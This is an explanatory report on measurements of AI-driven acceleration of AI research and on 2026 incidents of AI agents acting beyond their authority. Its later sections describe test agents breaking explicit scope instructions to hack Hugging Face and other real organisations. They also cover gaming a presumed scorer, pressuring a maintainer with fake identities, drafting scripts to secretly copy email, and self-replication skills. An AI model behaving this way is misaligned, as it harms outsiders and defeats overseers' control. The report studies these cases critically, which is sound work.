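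The second stage is more informative about human checks. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to Nvidia's in the adjusted ratings, but the median change on the tests was only two points. People had preferred the longer answer in 72% of clear votes, and one agent concluded from its data that length was "the only lever". The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came last in the first stage, when its typical answer was 61 tokens (words or parts of words) long. After the second stage its typical answer was 508 tokens long, and its rating was 172 points closer to that of Nvidia's assistant, but it had gained only four points on the tests. Some of the change in rating reflected a real improvement, since very short answers are often incomplete.

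The instructions never mentioned safety. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with the voters in the second stage, while its score on a test of helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. People judged every assistant in the experiment, but they could only check what they saw, which was two answers to their own questions, so they had little chance of noticing this change.

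The agents in RSI Arena trained a separate, smaller model, so they did not become better at research themselves. *RSI-Env* (2026), from Fudan University, lets each improved system run the next round. This loop has worked in some runs, but its gains are still small. Starting from a 27-billion-parameter model, one run raised accuracy on factual questions from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. Another raised accuracy on a mathematics exam from 53.3% to 56.7%, equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30. The paper also reports difficulty keeping gains in one ability while improving others.

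### Choosing worthwhile experiments

Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two on their own. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model then designs the next one. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one GPU. The eight tasks all come from AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers.

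This test has the best human baseline of the three. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably designs experiments more efficiently than the best expert on these tasks. GPT-4's was 0.03. The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

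The final scores, measured against the expert's, show no such acceleration and have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because the multiplier for a model that beats the expert depends only on how soon it passes the expert's final score. Recent models get to a good result much sooner, but the best result they reach in 40 hours has improved at the old pace. Getting there sooner is still useful to a laboratory that uses most of its compute on experiments, but it would be less useful to one that needs results nobody has reached before.

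Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. An AI model sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. None of the experts' submissions had a new component either, so forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent a method.

The transcripts do show that the strongest human experts were more careful than Claude Fable 5.1. These experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment. An unsupervised research loop that worked this way would keep many improvements that were due to chance.

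For four tasks, the researchers withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts did not try this version, and their results might have fallen too.

### From a test score to autonomy

TasteVal gave the models a problem chosen for them, even in the version without a visible score. Most of METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

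Evidence from work inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Those tasks are far shorter than a working week, although staff may also give harder tasks to better agents.

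A failed attempt at a test does almost no harm, because nobody builds on it. In a research project, the next step often depends on the last. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. Agents can catch some errors themselves. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent discovered all five known cases in which a helper agent had misreported its results, but it was much worse at noticing that the whole project was making no progress.

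Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, and a model that did so could deliberately hide what it can do. Other errors push the measurements up or down:

| Errors that overstate what a model can do alone | Errors that understate it |
|---|---|
| METR times people who are new to the project, so tasks look longer than they would to an insider. | Agents often run on small budgets. A TasteVal run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. |
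| Clear goals and quick automatic scores remove much of the difficulty of research. | Faulty agent software loses work. One of the runs by Kirgis and colleagues had to reset 14 times. |
| Testers miss some cheating and count it as success. | Testers count an attempt as a failure because the model cheated, even if it could have solved the task honestly. |
| A few lucky successes on long tasks raise the time horizon. | Testers can't always use the strongest model. Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues used a weaker one. |

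Nobody has measured most of these errors well enough to add them up. Errors that overstate a model's ability matter more to a company deciding whether it can do without its reviewers, since it would be trusting the agents with problems that have no answer key. For anyone who treats a low score as proof that a model is safe to leave alone, errors that understate its ability matter more.

People also stayed involved in all of these tests. In RSI Arena, they ran the computers, enforced the budgets and could end a session at any time. When the agents' jobs reserved so much memory that GPUs sat idle, Huang and colleagues imposed a limit. Within a minute, one agent had changed its jobs to comply.

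## Measurements of AI research inside the developers

Outside testers see only what a model does in a test. Developers also have records of real projects, including how often a person had to step in, and they published some of these records in 2026. A developer can measure how much of its code AI writes, how much of its research AI leads, how much more its staff get done with AI, or how fast its models improve. The pace of improvement is the most direct measure of whether the self-improvement loop is speeding up, but it is also the hardest to measure.

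### Code written and work led

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers' daily work has changed greatly, but the figure is only weak evidence of who is in charge, because engineers can still decide what gets built without writing the code themselves.

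Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a task without correction. In May 2026, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks staff assign changes from month to month.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research work by how much responsibility Claude takes for it. In a September 2026 post, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it runs the work under human supervision, so the share could in principle reach 100% with the human check still in place. Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings. Overly generous ratings would inflate the share, but they could explain the rise only if they had become much more generous since February.

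Even if the 26% share is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research runs. By the bottleneck formula above, research as a whole would run about 1.35 times as fast if that 26% took no time and the rest went on as before. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurement it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

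### More code and faster code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate from this figure the uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. Coding is only part of the job, so writing eight times as much code doesn't mean that output rises eightfold. He found that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, the uplift from coding agents alone is above 2 in all the economic models he considered.

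A toy version gives some idea of why. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking up experiments, and that code has a weight of one-third:

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

Eight times as much code, with the other work unchanged, then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. The weak point is the assumption that a line of Claude's code does as much as a line written by a person. If Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold and output rises only about 1.6 times. Kwa states this assumption. He also notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

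Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of labour overstates what the company gained.

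Anthropic also tests every new model on a task that doesn't depend on counting lines of code. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast, but might achieve more with a week.

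This is good evidence that Claude has become much better at a job that matters in AI research. It doesn't mean Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. The small model's code was presumably easier to speed up than code that a large team has been tuning for years, and someone had already set the goal and decided how to score it.

### What staff say about their own productivity

The largest figures are self-reported. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier was the median answer when Anthropic polled 130 research employees about Mythos Preview in March 2026. By October, staff using the best internal model reported gains of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

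People are not very good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

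The developers in the trial thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long as without AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's reported twelvefold gain to eightfold and its fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold. The trial therefore doesn't show that the reported gains are imaginary, and the tools have improved greatly since. But there is no reason to expect the error to stay the same size when the claimed gains are ten times larger.

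METR's later survey of AI use (METR 2026) gives lower figures. Respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered the trial.

The wording of a survey question also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly how the March poll was worded and how long people spent answering it. If Anthropic regards the survey as low-effort, Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, would like it to say so or leave the survey out. Employees who report being four times as productive might mean that they write code four times as fast, that they finish four times as many projects, or that they feel the week went well. Each would have different implications for the pace of research.

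Anthropic had relied on another staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, with coarse answer options and questionable framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but keeps the recommendations for a bigger survey with finer answer options.

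METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A survey on whether Claude can replace a researcher would miss this speedup, because respondents could answer no even if their laboratory were working twice as fast.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then looked for such a speed-up directly, working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

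METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and internal documents on research that AI systems had done autonomously. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of this data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted the detailed description and, in a few cases, withheld information as too sensitive.

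In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster".

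METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than they should have to. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down.

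METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a large effect, which makes its assessment somewhat more credible. It writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Most of the project's staff still came to believe that one had occurred, though they continued to disagree among themselves.

### How much the pace has changed

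METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

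change in pace = (points per year since October 2025) / (points per year before)

The result was 1.9, which means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Other choices of data and method give different results.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
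| The range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one published with Haiku because METR included data from newer, still unreleased models. The choice of dividing date can matter even more. In April, Anthropic estimated the change in pace using two dates. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the data was divided at Claude Opus 4.5, which is 1.86 times the old pace. The ratio was 4.28 when the data was divided at Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before the last model in the data. Estimates based on a few recent models can vary widely, and METR's full year of data is a clear improvement.

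The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

The content of the index probably matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because coding is more useful for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable for someone looking for early signs of such a loop, but METR warns that the index may overstate progress because software can usually check the answers to coding tasks. The models do much worse at research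 without an answer key, as described in the previous section.

The baseline could also mislead. If Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

Ramez Naam, who had criticised time horizons on similar grounds, read the evidence available before METR's report as a rise in the level of capability but not in its rate of growth. The two are hard to tell apart in a short series. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, and one exceptional model adds another 8. The index will gain 23 points in the 12 months around that jump, even though progress before and after it is no faster than usual. That is about 1.5 times the normal pace, which is also the lower end of METR's interval.

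thezvi thinks the unreleased models settle this. With public models alone, he concedes, one could argue for a single step at Mythos and no change in the rate otherwise, but the newer internal models continue along the steeper line. There are three of them, with training runs that finished between July and October 2026, so the steeper line has lasted longer than one jump. Still, only a handful of points lie beyond the jump, and Naam's reading will remain possible for the industry as a whole until other developers publish something comparable.

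### How much of the change is due to AI

AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a laboratory's speedup that comes from AI doing research, rather than from other causes such as hiring better people or buying more computers.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing at the old rate, which can explain only progress at the old pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI, along with other material, so the 80% estimate is the hardest of the main findings to check.

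The estimate can help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI, and two months later METR reported that the pace had roughly doubled. On the simplest reading, the acceleration is the 0.9 by which the pace exceeds its old level, and AI's share is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is less than a doubling. If the causes multiply instead of adding up, the result is 1.9^0.8, also about 1.7.

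So both findings could be true, but only narrowly. The same simple calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's interval for the index. The 80% figure is also for the current acceleration, whereas the 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing. AI's effect by October may therefore have been above 1.7.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for doubled progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". These statements are also compatible, because the earlier one concerns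 a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. According to KSL, METR also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

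People have stayed in charge of the research throughout this acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that the autonomous part would soon grow. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If METR is right about the pace, a laboratory can double its speed while people still choose the direction of its research. This fits the earlier point that acceleration and the loss of the human check are separate conditions.

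### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what each researcher gets done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about METR's figures.
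2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and also compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need even more uplift to keep up the new pace, perhaps tenfold.

To illustrate step 1, suppose the old pace is 1, with compute and algorithms each contributing 0.5. To reach a pace of 2 while compute still contributes 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before.

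Cotra stresses how extreme a tenfold uplift would be. It would be roughly as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Giving each researcher a team of ten wouldn't achieve it, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

Cotra notes that her answer fits surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in polls. The agreement shouldn't carry much weight. METR considers those polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Cotra acknowledges that her own estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, METR's lowest and highest figures for the change in pace, 1.3 and 3, give required uplifts of about 2.6 and 25, even before step 3.

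Even an uplift of around tenfold might not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because the required gain rises with a model's index score. Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold is 15% more research productivity per index point, compounded, which would have required about a tenfold gain from Claude Opus 4.8. The models behind the twelvefold reports are newer. If they score ten points higher than Opus 4.8, the required gain is nearly fortyfold, and a twelvefold gain is only about 10% per point, close to the 9% observed earlier. Anthropic has not published enough to determine how many points higher they score.

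### From measurements to forecasts

If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, each year brings two years of progress at the old pace. If it doubles again each year, the next two years bring four and then eight years' worth, twelve in total. Forecasts that start from METR's figure differ mostly in which of these they assume, and one year of data isn't enough to show which is right.

Cotra treats compounding as the reasonable default, since better AI should speed up researchers more, and they should then build better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which she says is much earlier than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. thezvi reads the report similarly. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows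 that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

METR looked for such bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute, for either training or experiments, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. Finding no obvious obstacle doesn't show that progress will compound, because a laboratory could avoid every bottleneck for a year and continue at its new pace without speeding up further.

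thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the share of Anthropic's internal research that Claude leads. Todd calculates that Claude would be leading this research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which makes his estimate look conservative, if anything. But the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest to hand over, and choosing research directions may well be among the last. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is slightly later, March 2028.

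A Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 gave dates about two decades later. The median expert put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong forecasting record) put it at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Todd and OpenAI refer to research in one field. The panel also answered months before METR published anything about Anthropic, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

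The rest of the gap is probably a real disagreement about what follows once AI can do AI research. Someone could accept both Todd's date and the panel's if they expect AI to need separate data and slow real-world experience in each field, but not easily if they expect automated researchers to extend AI quickly to law, medicine and management.

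## What acting free of human constraint would require

AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research and still stop when somebody switches them off, so automating research doesn't by itself free a system from human constraint. Premise 4 concerns a system that acts on its own decisions, and that could mean any of these situations:

| Situation | Did people permit the action? | Can people stop it? | Example |
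|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | Yes | A laboratory lets an agent choose and launch experiments overnight |
| Unauthorised action | No | Yes, once they notice | An agent under test reaches outside computers, and staff end its run |
| Unstoppable action | No, or they can no longer withdraw permission | No | A system runs on computers that its developer can't find or can't switch off |

Only AI action that people cannot stop would permanently remove the human check. When people delegate a decision to an AI system, they can ordinarily take it back. Action that nobody authorised is harder to judge because it can continue for a long time before anyone notices. Developers and testers disclosed several cases of such unauthorised action in 2026.

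### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to work alone and without open internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability.

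METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents then found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code inside its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

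Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. A month later, METR found that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be scored. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents on the message board had one of these. They soon worked out the flags by another route, but their written reasoning assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

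The instructions had told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in anyway. This is strong evidence that current models can break explicit instructions in large numbers, but weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because the research model was a prototype trained for persistence and OpenAI never intended to release it.

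### Breaches in other tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured third-party test environment that gave the models internet access. Anadolu Agency named the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Tribune Online lists a similar case from May, in which a Gemini model reached three companies from a misconfigured test.

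These cases show that a single configuration error can harm outsiders. They tell us less about whether the models would knowingly disobey, because an agent asked to break into a simulated company may have little reason to think the computers it reaches are real.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a third incident. In 122 runs, it tested seven models on a hacking challenge set on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all directed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

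Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about a fifth of its 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 attempts, and the remaining five models had none. The 19 actions weren't independent, since most came from a single agent pursuing one plan. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

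### Goals that outlast the task

For an action to become unstoppable, several things would probably have to come together:

- goals that last and that conflict with the system's instructions
- the ability to work unsupervised for a long time
- access to money and computers
- the ability to keep running somewhere else
- a failure by the people watching to notice in time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists a similar combination for what it calls an autonomous pathway: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and weak safeguards. According to the paper, these are not a universal checklist and would not be enough for a catastrophe.

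The 2026 incidents provide plenty of evidence that AI agents acted against instructions, but little that they had lasting goals. In July, nearly everything the agents did served the goal OpenAI had given them, which was to pass ExploitGym. When one of the main coordinating agents found no sign that Hugging Face's systems would help, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

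But the aim outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Pursuit of a high score doesn't fully explain that, but their training might. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

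An instruction with no end point could also replace a lasting goal. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that don't exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of BleepingComputer's reporting, reports that about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark involved, for administrators' credentials and private records. Within three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address that Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't confirm. Nobody had told them to hack anything, but in one sense they were following their instructions to keep looking for the answers.

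On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after a reset of its context (the text it was working from). The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects but isn't certain that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious hidden instructions. If that is right, training can cause a model to act against its instructions without pursuing any lasting goal.

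### Long work without supervision

The July agents kept their projects going for several days without human direction. They divided up the work, built shared tools and agreed on conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other. METR believes that they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. A time horizon measured on single agents would not reflect any gain from working together.

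The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering, as it was when agents attempted whole research projects. They spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, and by 13 July they still had no general way to do it. An independent system would have to notice mistakes like this on its own.

### Money, computers and copies

The agents got access to other people's computers, including a customer's rented workspace on a cloud service. They used these machines to run commands and move files, which takes little computing power. Running a leading AI model takes far more, and neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the agents ran a model outside OpenAI's systems.

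METR's investigation gives a rough idea of what independence would cost. METR used AI agents to go through the evidence, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use over six days, or around $67,000 a day. Running the agents would cost less than this because OpenAI's prices include a profit margin, and a system on stolen computers would pay nothing. Even so, a large group of agents would need either a substantial income or a large theft that nobody traced.

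To keep running after its developer shut it down, a model would also have to copy itself. In AISI's controlled tests of the skills this requires, models' success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But success in a controlled test doesn't show that a model could get out of a guarded laboratory, find enough computers and stay hidden.

A success rate on separate tasks can also overstate or understate what AI systems could do. If copying took five stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. But a group of agents making 30 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. Real attempts would be less independent, because a defence that stops one copy of a model will often stop the others.

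In July there was no sign that agents had survived elsewhere. A large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs. But some files they left behind survived, and a week later agents running on a different OpenAI model found them and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server.

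Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, warned in a September essay quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). Amodei knows the models well, and he offered this forecast in support of his call to slow the industry down.

### Noticing in time

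People can still stop a system if

time to notice + time to stop < time the system needs to get out of reach

AISI took up to three days to notice what its agents were doing, because the activity began on 25 July and the alert came on the 28th. It then ended every run within about an hour. OpenAI took longer. Its agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July, 11 days later. There had been earlier chances:

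| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board and probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which then failed | They took the server offline, fixed the flaw they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
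| 16–17 July | Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | They stopped the test, told Hugging Face and began shutting systems down |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the behaviour to May, more than two months before the attack. Some people at the company knew about the message board in June, but leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance when the tests resumed.

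Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. If they had needed only a day or two to become independent, OpenAI would have noticed too late. But they don't seem to have been trying to become independent, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about whether an agent that tried would succeed.

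### Loss of control or a badly configured test

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, Hindustan Times reports. He gave the example of OpenAI, which he said had lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure. The newspaper also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

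Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the important issues. AISI stresses that its agents did not break out of their isolated machines but reached the internet through access AISI had given them. The developers' filters were off in the OpenAI and AISI tests, some tasks were impossible, and the agents ran on the testers' computers. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

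Bad configuration gave the agents the opportunity, and in Anthropic's case it may explain nearly everything. But it doesn't explain why so many of OpenAI's agents took an opportunity that they had described in their own reasoning as out of scope. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as of security. Developers will make configuration errors again, and a well-aligned model is supposed to limit the damage.

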